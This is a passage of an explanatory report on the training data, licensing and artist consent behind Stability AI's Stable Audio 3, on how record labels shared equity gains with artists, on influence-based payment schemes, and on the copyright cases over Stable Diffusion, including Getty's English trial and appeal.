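| Freesound, CC Sampling+ | 11,454 | 1% | Anyone may rework the recording into something new, but not to advertise other products |

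Evans and colleagues give the number of files but not their total length in hours. Many Freesound recordings are short sound effects, so Freesound's share of the playing time is probably much lower than its 37% share of the files.

Stability AI used the same Freesound recordings to train an earlier open model, *Stable Audio Open 1.0*. According to its model card, that model was also trained on 13,874 recordings from the Free Music Archive, which the new report does not list. The report links to a page of attributions for the Freesound recordings, presumably to credit the creators whose licences require it.

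A Creative Commons licence is only valid if the person who uploaded the recording had the right to grant it. Someone could upload a pop song to Freesound and label it free to use. To catch such cases, Evans and colleagues used a sound-recognition program to flag every Freesound recording with at least 30 seconds of apparent music. They sent those to a content detection company and removed whatever it identified as copyrighted. This should have caught most well-known songs, but a 20-second clip of a hit would have been too short to flag. An obscure recording might also have passed if the company compares uploads with a database of known music. The researchers describe no similar check on the AudioSparx files, so they presumably relied on the library's contracts with its musicians.

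Stability AI trained the medium and large models on both sources throughout. It also started the two small models on both, then finished training the small music model on AudioSparx alone and the small sound-effects model on a higher-quality selection from Freesound.

### Nothing from the majors so far

The released models are poor evidence of what a model trained on the majors' catalogues would do. Composers often write library music as background for videos or adverts, while the majors' most valuable recordings are mostly songs by famous singers. A model trained on those songs might be much better at writing a memorable tune. It might also cause more trouble, because far more people would recognise a few copied bars of a hit than a copied piece of library music.

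No later model appears to have used a major label's catalogue. Two weeks after the funding round, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that the company's new revenue from AI music creation would grow as partners including Stability launched their own products, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). So Warner was still waiting for Stability's product in September 2026. Kyncl's comment also suggests that Warner expects the product to earn money for its artists. That would make more sense if the product used their music, but they could instead be paid for advice or the use of their names.

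Stability AI says in *Training data* that it has made "more data partnership deals" since the first two versions of Stable Audio. But Evans and colleagues list only AudioSparx and Freesound as data sources for version 3, so the other deals may be for different models.

### What AudioSparx's musicians agreed to

Stability AI has trained Stable Audio on AudioSparx material from the start, and used nothing else for versions 1.0 (September 2023) and 2.0 (April 2024). AudioSparx's whole catalogue has 1.2 million tracks, according to Post Magazine's *Music AI empowers AudioSparx's music licensing platform*. The Decoder put the collection used for those two versions at over 800,000 files, almost the same number as in 2026, which suggests that Stability AI has kept using much the same files. If so, musicians who left AudioSparx after 2023 may still have music in the training data.

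Stability AI agreed to share revenue from the model with rights holders in return for the music. Ed Newton-Rex, who led its audio team at the time, confirmed this publicly but did not give the percentage or explain how AudioSparx would divide the money. The payment per track could be tiny. For example, if the model earned $1 million and Stability AI split 10% of that equally among 806,284 files, each file's share would be about 12 cents.

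Stability AI says that all of AudioSparx's artists could opt out, but it does not say how many did. Under an opt-out, a musician who misses the email counts as having agreed. Stability AI's *Stable Audio vs. competitors* notes that ElevenLabs has opt-in deals with Merlin, an agency for independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt, under which participants receive royalties.

One musician's lawsuit suggests that opting out may offer little legal protection. Jerry Anders, who records as Anders Manga, sued Stability AI and AudioSparx's owner, Navarr Enterprises, without a lawyer in December 2025. He alleged that the companies kept using his music after he ended his relationship with AudioSparx and opted out of the training deal that year, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musician Anders Manga (Jerry Anders) files pro se copyright complaint* (2025).

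The court dismissed his claim in March 2026 because his contract with AudioSparx allowed the training. In May it refused to reconsider. That order, *Anders v. Stability AI US Services Corp* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, quotes the main terms:

- Anders gave AudioSparx a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to sub-license his music "for all types of commercial and consumer uses".
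- AudioSparx automatically included new artists in eligible outside distribution deals.
- They had ten days to opt out of those deals. After that, a musician could leave only if AudioSparx agreed.

Anders produced public statements in which the companies had said artists could opt into or out of the AI training. The two sides still disagree about whether he had a reasonable chance to do so. The court decided that this didn't matter to his copyright claim, because the statements could not change the rights he had already signed away.

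The court was more sympathetic to Anders when AudioSparx's owner asked him to pay $52,152 in legal fees. It refused the request in a second *Anders v. Stability AI US Services Corp* order (2026), partly because the companies may share the blame for the confusion over opting out. It also noted that Anders appears to have earned less than $100 in royalties during his ten years with AudioSparx. That is one musician's total from all uses, so it is weak evidence of what AI training pays. His contract was about ten years old, and he is very unlikely to have had a music generator in mind when he signed it.

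Stability AI therefore seems to have had a legal right to use his music, whether or not he wanted it to. Modrzejewski and colleagues make the same distinction for the whole industry, arguing that a licensing deal between companies does not prove that the musicians consented or were paid fairly.

### Why Ed Newton-Rex resigned

Newton-Rex, a composer who had worked on AI music for 13 years, built the first Stable Audio and chose to license its training data. He resigned in November 2023 over Stability AI's position on fair use. In a 23-page response to the US Copyright Office's request for comments on AI, the company had called AI development an "acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use" of existing content, protected by fair use.

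Newton-Rex's *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI* objects to training models on people's work without permission. He argued that generative models can produce works that compete with the ones they learned from, which bears on the fair use factor about the market for the original. He also thought such training was morally wrong, whatever the law allows, when the model may replace the people whose work it was trained on. He told the BBC that this was "exploitative", according to *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*.

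Stability AI's case depends largely on the claim that training is "transformative", because courts are more willing to excuse copying that gives a work a new purpose. On this view, developers copy songs to train a model in how music works, not to offer listeners the songs themselves. Complete Music Update's *Tech companies insist training AI models with existing content is fair use* (2023) reported that other technology companies made similar arguments to the Copyright Office. Mostaque, then chief executive, replied to Newton-Rex on X that fair use "supports creative development".

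The legal disagreement is mainly about whether competition from new AI-made music counts as market harm, which is the "market dilution" question in the Suno case. If it does, Newton-Rex has a strong argument.

Despite resigning, Newton-Rex thanked Mostaque for letting him build a licensed product and said Stability AI took a more nuanced view than some of its competitors. He also accepted that licensing would not work for every developer. Licensing was easier for him than for most because one library could supply enough instrumental music, while the images used to train Stable Diffusion came from all over the web.

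The company's tone has changed under Akkaraju. In a July 2025 interview, he said Stability AI was working on a marketplace where artists could offer their work for training and get paid, according to PetaPixel's *Stability AI Wants a Spotify-Type Model for Images and AI Training Data* (2025). In the same interview, he described the company's use of "free-to-use data" as "the right way", according to *Policy & Ethics* from Music AI, a software company that works with AudioSparx. "Free-to-use" could mean Creative Commons works or anything people can find online.

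When Stability AI launched Stable Audio 3.0 in May 2026, it went further and used unlicensed training as an argument against its competitors, warning that some other open models "carry the risks associated with being trained on unlicensed music", as Music Business Worldwide reported. However, it doesn't appear to have withdrawn its 2023 position on fair use, which could still help it in lawsuits over its image models.

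### What "commercially safe" promises

Stability AI advertises Stable Audio 3.0 as "commercially safe" and offers legal indemnification under its Enterprise licence, which organisations need for commercial use once their annual revenue passes $1 million. The free Community License lets smaller users own and sell what they make, but does not include the indemnification.

If the owner of an existing piece sues a film studio for generating a track that resembles it, Stability AI should cover at least some of the studio's costs, provided the studio has an Enterprise licence. A freelance composer who used the same model without that licence would probably have to pay for a lawyer alone.

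An indemnity like the studio's usually has a cap and excludes some cases, such as deliberate imitation of a particular song. It also depends on the company's ability to pay, and Stability AI was struggling to pay its bills as recently as 2024. The new funding of $76 million helps, but several large claims would quickly use it up.

In the United States, music made entirely by a machine has no copyright. If a customer releases a track straight from the model, others may be free to copy it, even if the customer owns the output. Stability AI can promise not to claim the track for itself, but that promise doesn't give the customer a copyright.

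The licensed data makes a lawsuit over training much less likely, and the Anders ruling supports the AudioSparx part of it. But Evans and colleagues go too far in saying that artists and developers can use the models "without legal concerns", because permission to train on a recording doesn't necessarily include permission to publish a near-copy of it. If the model reproduced a CC BY recording, for example, a user who released the result without crediting the creator could be breaking the licence.

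### Does it copy its training music?

Evans and colleagues report no test of whether Stable Audio 3 reproduces its training recordings, a problem known as memorisation. Their quality scores don't measure this, because a perfect copy of a good track would also score well.

The model is far too small to store all the audio it was trained on. The medium version's transformer has 1.4 billion weights for 1.28 million training files, or about 1,100 weights per file. A three-minute track takes up nearly 500,000 numbers even in the model's compressed format. The model could still memorise a few tracks, and it has much more room to do so than Stable Diffusion, which has only about one weight per training image.

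Duplicates in the training data are the most likely cause of memorisation, since Stable Diffusion's developers saw it with images that appeared more than once. Music libraries often sell the same piece in several lengths and mixes, and Evans and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates.

A basic test would be to give the model the descriptions of its own training tracks, generate several versions of each, and have a program search for close matches. Stability AI has everything it needs to run this test. Outsiders could run part of it because the medium model's weights and the Freesound recordings are public, but they would need AudioSparx's help to check most of the music.

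## What do artists gain or lose?

If a record company makes money on its Stability AI shares, its musicians get part of it only if the company chooses to share it or a contract requires it to. Royalties are an artist's contractual share of what their recordings earn, so they don't include gains on shares. None of the three major record companies appears to have promised to share gains from Stability AI. The best guide to what they might do is how they handled their Spotify shares, which all three acquired early on and later sold in whole or in part.

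### What the majors did with their Spotify shares

Spotify granted Warner a 4% stake as part of licensing deals first signed in 2008, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner sells entire stake in Spotify, crediting artists with $126m* (2018). Universal took 5% the same year. The sales came much later, and Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026) compares them:

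| | Sony | Warner | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of its stake sold | Half, in 2018 | All, in 2018 | About a sixth, in the first half of 2026 |
| Proceeds | $768 million | $504 million | $467 million |
| Artists' share | Total unknown | $126 million | Undisclosed, perhaps $131 million |
| Did unpaid advances reduce the payment? | No | Yes | No, under its stated policy |

The last row caused the most argument. An advance is money that a record company pays a musician up front and then recovers from their royalties. Suppose a musician's royalties have yet to cover $50,000 of an advance, and their share of the Spotify money is $10,000. Sony would pay them the $10,000, while Warner would keep it and reduce the balance to $40,000. If the musician's royalties never covered the rest, Warner's credit would be worth nothing to them. A significant part of Warner's $126 million therefore stayed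 with Warner.

The companies also divided the money differently. Warner worked out what fraction of its Spotify revenue each track had earned between October 2008 and March 2018. It multiplied that fraction by the sale proceeds and then applied the artist's normal royalty rate, according to Music Week's *Warner Music Group letter reveals Spotify windfall terms for artists* (2018).

Sony averaged each artist's share of its Spotify revenue with their share of its revenue from all formats. This helped musicians who had sold many CDs or downloads before streaming took off. Music Business Worldwide's *Revealed how Sony's $750m Spotify equity cash will be shared with artists* gives the example of an artist who brought in 0.33% of Sony's Spotify revenue and 0.5% of its total revenue. The average, 0.415%, of $750 million is about $3.11 million. At a royalty rate of 16%, the artist would receive $498,000.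 Sony's calculation covered nearly 100,000 artists, so most must have received far less.

Universal kept its shares longer. As a condition of her 2018 contract, Taylor Swift required Universal to share the proceeds of any sale of its Spotify shares with its artists, without deducting their unpaid advances. When Universal announced in April 2026 that it would sell half its stake, it confirmed that "artists will share in the proceeds", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal is selling 50% of its Spotify stake, generating around $1.4 billion* (2026). Universal has not said what percentage they will get. The $131 million in the table assumes 28%, a figure Music Business Worldwide derived from an investor's failed takeover proposal for Universal.

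Shareholders may not welcome payments to artists from the sale. On a call with Universal's management, a bank analyst asked how much of the proceeds would be lost to "leakage", meaning tax and payments to artists. Ingham reported the question with some distaste in *On… Universal, Spotify, Virgin, and the 'leakage' causing analyst discomfort*.

Artists have had little success in forcing labels to share the value of their equity stakes. The rap duo Black Sheep sued Universal in 2023, alleging that it had accepted lower royalties from Spotify in return for shares and owed its artists about $750 million. Universal called the claim "patently false and absurd". The duo's 1990 contract promised them half of the "net receipts" from their recordings, but counted only money "solely attributable" to those recordings. The judge ruled that shares in Spotify could not be traced to any one artist's work,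 according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal prevails in lawsuit alleging it owed artists $750m in Spotify royalties*. She also found that the duo sued years too late. Other contracts may be more generous, but a musician would need a clause that clearly covers shares.

### Would Stability AI be different?

Artists have a weaker claim to a share of the record companies' gains from Stability AI than they had with Spotify. The record companies got their Spotify shares alongside deals to license artists' music, so artists could argue that their work had helped to pay for the shares. The companies apparently bought their Stability AI shares with cash, and there is no known licence for their catalogues. The artists' case would be stronger if Stability AI had sold the shares cheaply in return for access to musicians, but there is no evidence that it did.

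The major labels' existing promises to share equity proceeds with artists don't clearly apply to Stability AI. Warner's 2016 policy covered proceeds from "our equity in streaming services", and Stability AI is not a streaming service. Sony's letter to artists was about its Spotify holding. In 2018, Universal referred more broadly to "any proceeds of an equity sale", but it was answering questions about Spotify.

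The sums would also be small. If an average stake in the round grew tenfold and artists received a quarter of the gain, the proportion Warner used for Spotify, they would share about $15.5 million. Divided among 100,000 artists, that is $155 each, and part of it could go toward unpaid advances. Musicians have much more to gain or lose from the terms on which record companies license their work to AI companies.

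### What the majors have promised on consent and income

Universal made its best-known promise on consent in October 2025, about two weeks before the Stability AI alliance. In a memo to staff, which appears in Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG's AI policy*, chief executive Lucian Grainge wrote that Universal would not license a model that uses an artist's voice, or one that makes new songs incorporating an artist's existing songs, unless the artist consents.

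Complete Music Update's *Lucian Grainge says artist consent will be sought on AI deals* (2025) pointed out that this implies Universal will not necessarily ask artists before licensing their music for other AI uses, such as training. It also argued that Universal had mainly promised to ask in cases where its lawyers expected to need consent anyway. Stable Audio makes instrumental music, so a future version trained on Universal's recordings might fall outside the promise unless it reworked recognisable songs.

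Universal has offered artists more in some deals. In Music Business Worldwide's *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, Newton-Rex, who now runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed training data, praised the settlement. He wrote that artists can choose whether to join Udio's new platform, and that those who do will be paid both for training and for songs that obviously draw on their work. *Spotify Turns AI Fan Covers Into Artist Paychecks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Universal also licensed recordings and songs to Spotify in May 2026 for a planned AI remix tool, which will include only artists and songwriters who choose to take part.

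Warner's agreement with Udio likewise covers the voices and compositions of people "who choose to participate" and promises them credit and payment, according to ETCentric's *WMG Resolves Litigation with Udio in a Big Week for AI Music*. Axios reported that Warner also said its artists and songwriters will share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, but Warner did not give the percentage.

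In the same note to staff, Kyncl listed Stability AI among the partners he expects to launch services on which fans "remix and interact with music they know and love", but Warner's agreement with Stability AI was for professional tools. He may have been grouping several partners loosely, or the two companies may be planning an unannounced service for fans. A remix service would need permission to use Warner's songs, and artists could then expect income from it.

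Sony appears to have said less in public about consent and AI income than the other two majors. It did promise in 2018 to keep sharing the proceeds as it sold the rest of its Spotify shares. In their statements on AI deals, none of the majors says what happens to gains on shares in AI companies.

### What artists' groups want

Artists' groups seem to have said little about the Stability AI round. Their objections are mostly to the major record companies' AI deals in general. *Action Required*, by the UK's Council of Music Makers, comes closest to addressing the shares. It says musicians should receive a fair part of all AI income, "including lump sum payments, equity and legal settlements". Under that rule, record companies would have to share any gain on Stability AI with musicians, even if they had bought the shares with their own money. The companies could reasonably reply that artists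 would not have shared the loss if the investment had failed.

On 22 June 2026, two months before the round, a coalition of groups representing artists, songwriters and managers sent record companies and publishers an open letter. Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) counted 31 organisations, while Music Week counted 29. They made three demands:

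- artists and songwriters must be able to refuse to have their music used in AI systems
- each deal must make clear what percentage goes to the creator, the record company or publisher, and the AI company
- creators must get clear and timely information about the deals

The letter says record companies are telling artists with existing contracts that they will be opted in to AI uses by default, according to AXS TV. It also says artists signing new contracts have to give up moral, image and personality rights without negotiation (The Line of Best Fit, *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements*, 2026). Annabella Coldrick, who runs the UK's Music Managers Forum, told the record companies, "These rights are not yours to sell." She reminded them that artists had supported them in demanding consent from AI developers, and wanted "the same courtesy" in return (Music Business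 Worldwide, *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*).

She may often be wrong legally, because many musicians have signed their recording rights over to a record company, and an old contract can permit uses that nobody foresaw, as the Anders case over AudioSparx showed. The groups' moral argument is stronger, since the major record companies themselves say that training on music without its owner's permission is wrong.

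The Music Artists Coalition, a US group founded by the artist manager Irving Azoff, raised more practical questions after Universal's settlement with Udio. It asked whether artists would receive settlement money or have it set against their advances, the same issue as in the Spotify dispute. It also asked what happens when the writers or performers of one track disagree about AI training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. The law firm Manatt, one of whose partners sits on the coalition's board, asked similar questions about both the Udio and Stability AI deals, including whether artists could audit the accounts and find out how often an AI platform used their work.

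A promise to consult "artists" may not include session musicians, who play on other people's records. The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner in June 2026, alleging that both companies had licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the union members who played on them.

The major labels have answered this question publicly only in general terms. Grainge wrote in his memo that AI products "could constitute a significant source of new future revenue" for artists and songwriters, and that Universal had teams to bring them these opportunities. Kyncl called licensing Warner's "most effective lever" for protecting artists and songwriters. Both may be right, but without percentages an artist cannot judge whether a deal is good.

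### Paying by influence

Even if musicians are given a generous percentage, the money still has to be divided among them. Spotify counts how often people play each track, but a music generator has no such count. One proposed solution is to estimate how much each track influenced a particular result and pay in proportion.

In its simplest form, the method compares two versions of the model, one trained on everything and one trained without a certain track. If the second version is worse at producing the result, the missing track must have helped. The calculation is:

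influence of a track = error without the track − error with all tracks

payment for a track = fund × (its influence ÷ the total influence of all tracks)

The error measures how badly the model predicts the generated music. If removing a track doesn't increase the error, the track gets nothing.

Suppose a model has learned from three tracks, a customer generates a new piece, and 30 cents of the fee goes to musicians. The model's error on the new piece is 0.200 when it has learned from all three:

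| Track removed | Error without it | Influence | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.260 | 0.060 | 18 cents |
| B | 0.230 | 0.030 | 9 cents |
| C | 0.210 | 0.010 | 3 cents |

Near-copies can make these payments unfair. Suppose the training data also includes a second mix of track A, and the error with everything included is still 0.200. Removing either mix now changes the error very little, because the model can learn the same things from the other one. If each mix has an influence of only 0.005, the two earn 3 cents each, while B gets 18 cents and C gets 6. Supplying an extra version has reduced the total for A's owner from 18 cents to 6. A payment system could avoid this by removing all versions of a piece together when it measures influence, but it would first have to find them. Songs that share a style without being copies would cause a milder form of the same problem.

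The amount of computation is another obstacle. Stable Audio 3 was trained on about 1.28 million files, so the exact method would mean retraining it about 1.28 million times. A method that needs less computation uses the finished model to calculate how a training track would adjust the weights, and how the generated piece would adjust them if it were a training example. If the two adjustments are in much the same direction, the track gets a high score.

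These scores are estimates, and they are hard to check for a large model. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical music differ slightly. Removing one file in 1.28 million may well change the model less than this random variation does. Scores for a whole catalogue should be more dependable, because removing thousands of tracks has a bigger effect. The method may therefore work better for dividing money between record companies than between individual musicians.

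Paying the musicians whose work a generated song most resembles would be simpler, but resemblance doesn't prove influence. In *The Artist is Present*, Coelho (2025) prompted Udio with combinations of descriptive tags and got music close to the styles of Bon Iver and Philip Glass without naming either. Coelho takes this as evidence that Udio trained on their recordings. But a model could also learn much of a famous musician's style from imitators, and a payment based on resemblance would then go to the famous musician instead of the imitators.

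Universal has not said whether its call for "accurate attribution" means measuring influence in this way.

### Competition and jobs

Independent producers with revenue under $1 million could gain from Stable Audio without any deal, since they can use the open models for free. Composers of background music for adverts and videos probably have the most to lose, because the model generates the kind of music they sell and was trained on a library of it.

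Universal has played down the threat AI music poses to its business. Nash told analysts in April 2026 that the company's share of the recorded music market had reached its highest level since 2013, in a year when tens of thousands of AI tracks appeared every day. Nash called this "empirical disproof" of the idea that AI music was behind any loss of market share, according to Ingham. But in court, Universal argues that AI-made songs from Suno dilute the market for existing music. Both claims could be true if the damage is still to come or mainly affects smaller musicians. For example, a company with Universal's catalogue can keep its market share while a composer of advertising music loses half their work.

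For people who make games and films, jobs matter more than royalties. Their employer usually owns what they produce, so EA could probably train a model on its staff's textures without asking each artist. Even a perfect system for paying owners according to their work's influence on the model would then pay EA. Concept artists also object that Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures without their makers' permission, a complaint that illustrators are pursuing in court.

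Game performers have won some protection. Members of the US union SAG-AFTRA went on strike against EA and other large games companies from July 2024 to June 2025, largely over AI. The resulting contract requires companies to get a performer's consent before using a digital replica of them. It does not cover the artists who create surfaces and environments, whose work EA and Stability AI want to speed up.

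Stability AI has said its researchers will work directly with EA's artists, so some of them may be able to shape the tools. They will have less say over what EA does with the time the tools save. It could make more detailed games with the same staff or similar games with fewer people. EA's new owners have a reason to prefer a smaller staff, because their buyout left the company with substantial debt, as The Next Web noted.

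## Which copyright cases does the company still face?

Stability AI faces at least four copyright cases, one in England and three in California, all over the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. No court appears to have found that the company infringed copyright. None of the four cases involves its music model, and a court has dismissed Jerry Anders's claim over that model.

| Who is suing | Where | What the case is about | Latest known stage |
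|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images | England | Distributing Stable Diffusion in the UK | Appeal heard in November 2026, apparently no judgment by early December |
| Getty Images | Northern California | Training on Getty's pictures | Pre-trial |
| Sarah Andersen and other artists | Northern California | Training on artists' pictures | Main claims going ahead since August 2024 |
| Evox Productions | California | Training on car photographs | Filed in July 2026 |

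### A list of links to billions of pictures

Every version of Stable Diffusion in the English case was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a dataset that LAION announced in March 2022. LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion web links to pictures, each with a caption, and does not contain the pictures themselves. LAION's researchers compiled it without asking the pictures' owners. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pictures with "alt text", the hidden description that a website attaches to an image.

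Pictures must be downloaded from their links before a model can be trained on them. Stability AI described this step to the High Court of England and Wales, and the judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) is the fullest public account of how the model was made. The training process saved a copy of each picture on Amazon's cloud storage, then made temporary copies in the graphics chips' memory. The American cases are mainly about this copying.

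Getty licenses photographs and videos to newspapers, advertisers and other customers. Its websites display every picture with a Getty Images or iStock watermark, and only customers who take a licence get a copy without one. Stability AI admitted, for the purposes of the English case, that one part of the LAION-5B dataset included about 12.3 million of Getty's images. It would not say how many it had trained on, because developers filter the dataset before each training run. The judge, Joanna Smith, declined to settle the number.

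In an internal chat on 7 June 2022, more than two months before Stable Diffusion's public release, Mostaque and others at Stability AI discussed the need to get "watermarks out of the dataset". They expected people to complain about not being paid for work used to train the model, and predicted "a ton of noise over it" even if the training turned out to be legal.

### What Getty dropped at trial

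Getty sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, and the case went to trial in June 2025. Getty had accused the company of copying its pictures during training, producing pictures that copied them, and infringing its database rights. It dropped all three claims shortly before closing arguments.

The training claim failed for lack of evidence that anyone had trained the model in the UK. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, and the Amazon computers used for training were elsewhere. Getty dropped the claim about the model's output because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced the pictures at issue. That block gave Getty most of what it could have won on the claim. The database claim depended on the other two.

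Getty's remaining claims were over trade marks and secondary infringement, which covers people who deal in copies that someone else may have made. Suppose a factory abroad presses pirated DVDs. A British court may have no power over the factory, but a shop that imports the discs is liable if it knows, or has reason to believe, that they are pirated. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were like the discs because they were made unlawfully abroad and Stability AI then brought them into the UK.

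Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported "article" is an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The court therefore had to imagine that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain, and decide whether the weights would then count as an infringing copy.

### Is a model an "infringing copy"?

Stability AI argued that an article must be a physical object, which a downloaded file is not. Smith rejected this in her judgment of 4 November 2025 and found that a set of weights can be an article. She reasoned that people now make and exchange most copies electronically, and that authors would lose protection if the rule covered only discs and paper.

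Getty still lost, because Smith held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. She relied partly on the Act's use of the word elsewhere, where copying means reproducing a work in some material form. She also relied on an earlier case about a memory chip, which was an infringing copy only while it briefly held copied material. In her view, Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy of any of Getty's pictures. They were "purely the product of the patterns and features" that the model had learned.

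Getty had agreed that the model stored none of its pictures, so neither side tested this. Smith also had unchallenged evidence from an expert, Professor Brox, that LAION-5B's pictures take up about 220 terabytes, tens of thousands of times more than the model (Barry Sookman, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025). The model is therefore too small to store them all, but it could still memorise the occasional picture, as its own developers had noticed.

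Smith also set out what she would have decided if she was wrong about the law. These findings will matter a great deal if Getty wins its appeal:

- Downloading the weights to a computer in the UK counts as importing them. There may have been millions of such downloads.
- Stability AI was responsible for distributing version 2 and the later SDXL models through Hugging Face.
- It knew that the training data came from the web without the owners' consent and included pictures with Getty's watermark.
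- Using the model through DreamStudio imports nothing, because the computers and the weights stay abroad.

Stability AI largely avoids liability for the first Stable Diffusion, the version that made the company famous. Smith held that it was not legally responsible for that version's release on the Munich researchers' pages. Its smaller role in the release helped it in court, although it had promoted the release as its own.

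### The watermark finding

Getty did win narrowly on trade marks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on so many watermarked pictures that they sometimes added a distorted watermark to the images they generated. Smith found that Stability AI had infringed the Getty Images marks with version 2 and the iStock marks with version 1, but only where people used version 1 through the company's own services.

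She based this on three example pictures, including one of a Japanese temple garden, and said it was impossible to know how many similar ones British users had made. There was no evidence that anyone in the UK had produced a watermark with the later models. She also rejected Getty's claim that the watermarks had damaged its reputation, and called her findings in its favour "historic and extremely limited in scope".

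Getty Images (2025) called the result "a significant win for intellectual property owners" in a same-day statement. Getty has a point on one issue, because the court rejected Stability AI's argument that users were responsible for any watermarks they generated and held the company that supplied the model responsible instead. Otherwise, the statement overstates a small victory. In December, the court ordered Getty to pay 69.4% of Stability AI's legal costs, even after allowing for the trade mark win, according to the law firm CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

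### The arguments on appeal

On 16 December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she wrote that the appeal had a real prospect of success and that no court had considered the question before. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks.

The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026, as Pinsent Masons announced at the time in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Judgments usually follow a hearing within a month or two, according to Popple and Acton (2026), two lawyers at Taylor Wessing, so this one could come by mid-January 2027.

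Getty's main argument is that Smith added a condition to the Act's definition of "infringing copy". In Getty's view, the definition depends on how an article was made and does not require the article ever to have contained a copy. Getty also argues that she was wrong to consider only the finished weights and ignore their development, which involved copying millions of pictures. As a matter of policy, it argues that if Stability AI is right, a company can do its copying in a country where that is legal or hard to prove, and then bring the results to Britain.

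Stability AI argued at trial that Parliament chose the word "copy" deliberately, and that the rule is about dealing in copies. Getty's reading could reach very far. If a bakery abroad photocopied a cookbook unlawfully for its staff and exported the cakes, the cakes might be caught even though they contain none of the cookbook's text, because the bakers used unlawful copies to make them. Getty would answer that a model has a closer connection to the pictures than a cake has to a photocopy, because every training picture adjusts the model's weights directly. But it is difficult to find words in the Act that separate the two cases. Popple and Acton expect the Court of Appeal to have such consequences in mind, though they think the point is arguable either way and describe the court as fairly friendly to owners of intellectual property.

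They also expected Stability AI to renew its argument that an "article" must be a physical object. If the judges accept that, Stability AI wins without any ruling on what a copy is. That result would be even better for AI companies, because a downloaded model would fall outside secondary infringement even if it contained copies.

Even if Getty won its appeal, the court would still have to decide whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright, as Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* points out. Getty would also have to show which pictures it has the right to sue over. Many belong to the photographers, and Getty can sue over those only if it holds an exclusive licence that meets the Act's requirements. Smith found that seven of the sample contracts did not meet them.

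### The record industry on Getty's side

The BPI, the UK record industry's trade body, intervened in the appeal to support Getty against Stability AI. An intervener is not a party to the case but can put its own arguments to the judges. Universal, Sony and Warner, which now own part of Stability AI, all have UK businesses that belong to the BPI.

The three majors have only a small stake in Stability AI, but the legal question affects their whole British business. If Smith's ruling stands, a developer can train a music model abroad on British recordings and offer the weights for download in the UK without committing secondary infringement, as long as the weights contain no copies of the recordings. Record companies also have reason to oppose the argument that secondary infringement covers only physical objects, since most music is now distributed as files.

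A ruling for Getty would do little direct harm to the part of Stability AI that interests the record companies. The company's music model was trained on licensed data, so making it in Britain should not have infringed anyone's copyright. The developer of an open music model trained on unlicensed recordings would face more legal risk. But the ruling might not help much against Suno, because its users reach its model through a website, and under Smith's reasoning about DreamStudio, that does not import anything.

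The three majors' membership in the BPI does not prove that any of them asked it to intervene, and the BPI also represents hundreds of independent record companies. But the BPI is unlikely to have intervened against the wishes of its three largest members.

### Getty's second lawsuit

Getty's American case is about the training itself, so Getty doesn't need the theory about imports. Getty first sued in Delaware, then withdrew the case and refiled it in the Northern District of California. The case was at the pre-trial stage in December 2025, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, and there has been no reported ruling on fair use since.

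Getty said it would take "findings of fact" from the English judgment into this case, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*. The judgment may help less than Getty hopes. The judge recorded Stability AI's position that training took place outside the UK but made no finding about where. Stability AI admitted the figure of 12.3 million for the English case only. The internal chat may be more useful to Getty because it is now public.

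The two sides also disagreed over how the English court's final order should describe the claims Getty had abandoned. Getty wanted "discontinued", because it feared Stability AI would tell an American court that an English one had already rejected the claims. Smith chose "dismissed", because Getty had pursued them through a whole trial at great expense. But she required the order to explain that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could suggest she had ruled on them.

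### The artists and the car photographs

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in January 2023. More artists joined later, and the plaintiffs added Runway as a defendant. They want to make the case a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position.

The artists argue that Stable Diffusion itself contains compressed copies of their work, so anyone who distributes the model distributes those copies. Getty dropped this argument in its English case. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed this claim and the claim about copying during training to proceed. He decided only that the claims were plausible, and the artists still have to prove them.

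The artists quoted Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Taken literally, this is false, because no known method could do it, and Stability AI gave evidence to the contrary in London. But the statement still made the artists' task easier because it came from the defendant's founder.

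Evox Productions, which photographs cars, filed the newest case in July 2026 against Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt. It alleges that they used at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Evox may have sued too late, because American copyright claims normally have a three-year time limit and Stable Diffusion came out almost four years before the lawsuit. Evox could argue that it discovered the copying later, or that newer models started a new three-year period.

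### Fair use after *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Stability AI's main defence in all three American cases is likely to be fair use. The four factors are:

- the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it gives the work a new purpose
- the nature of the original, with more protection for creative works than for factual ones
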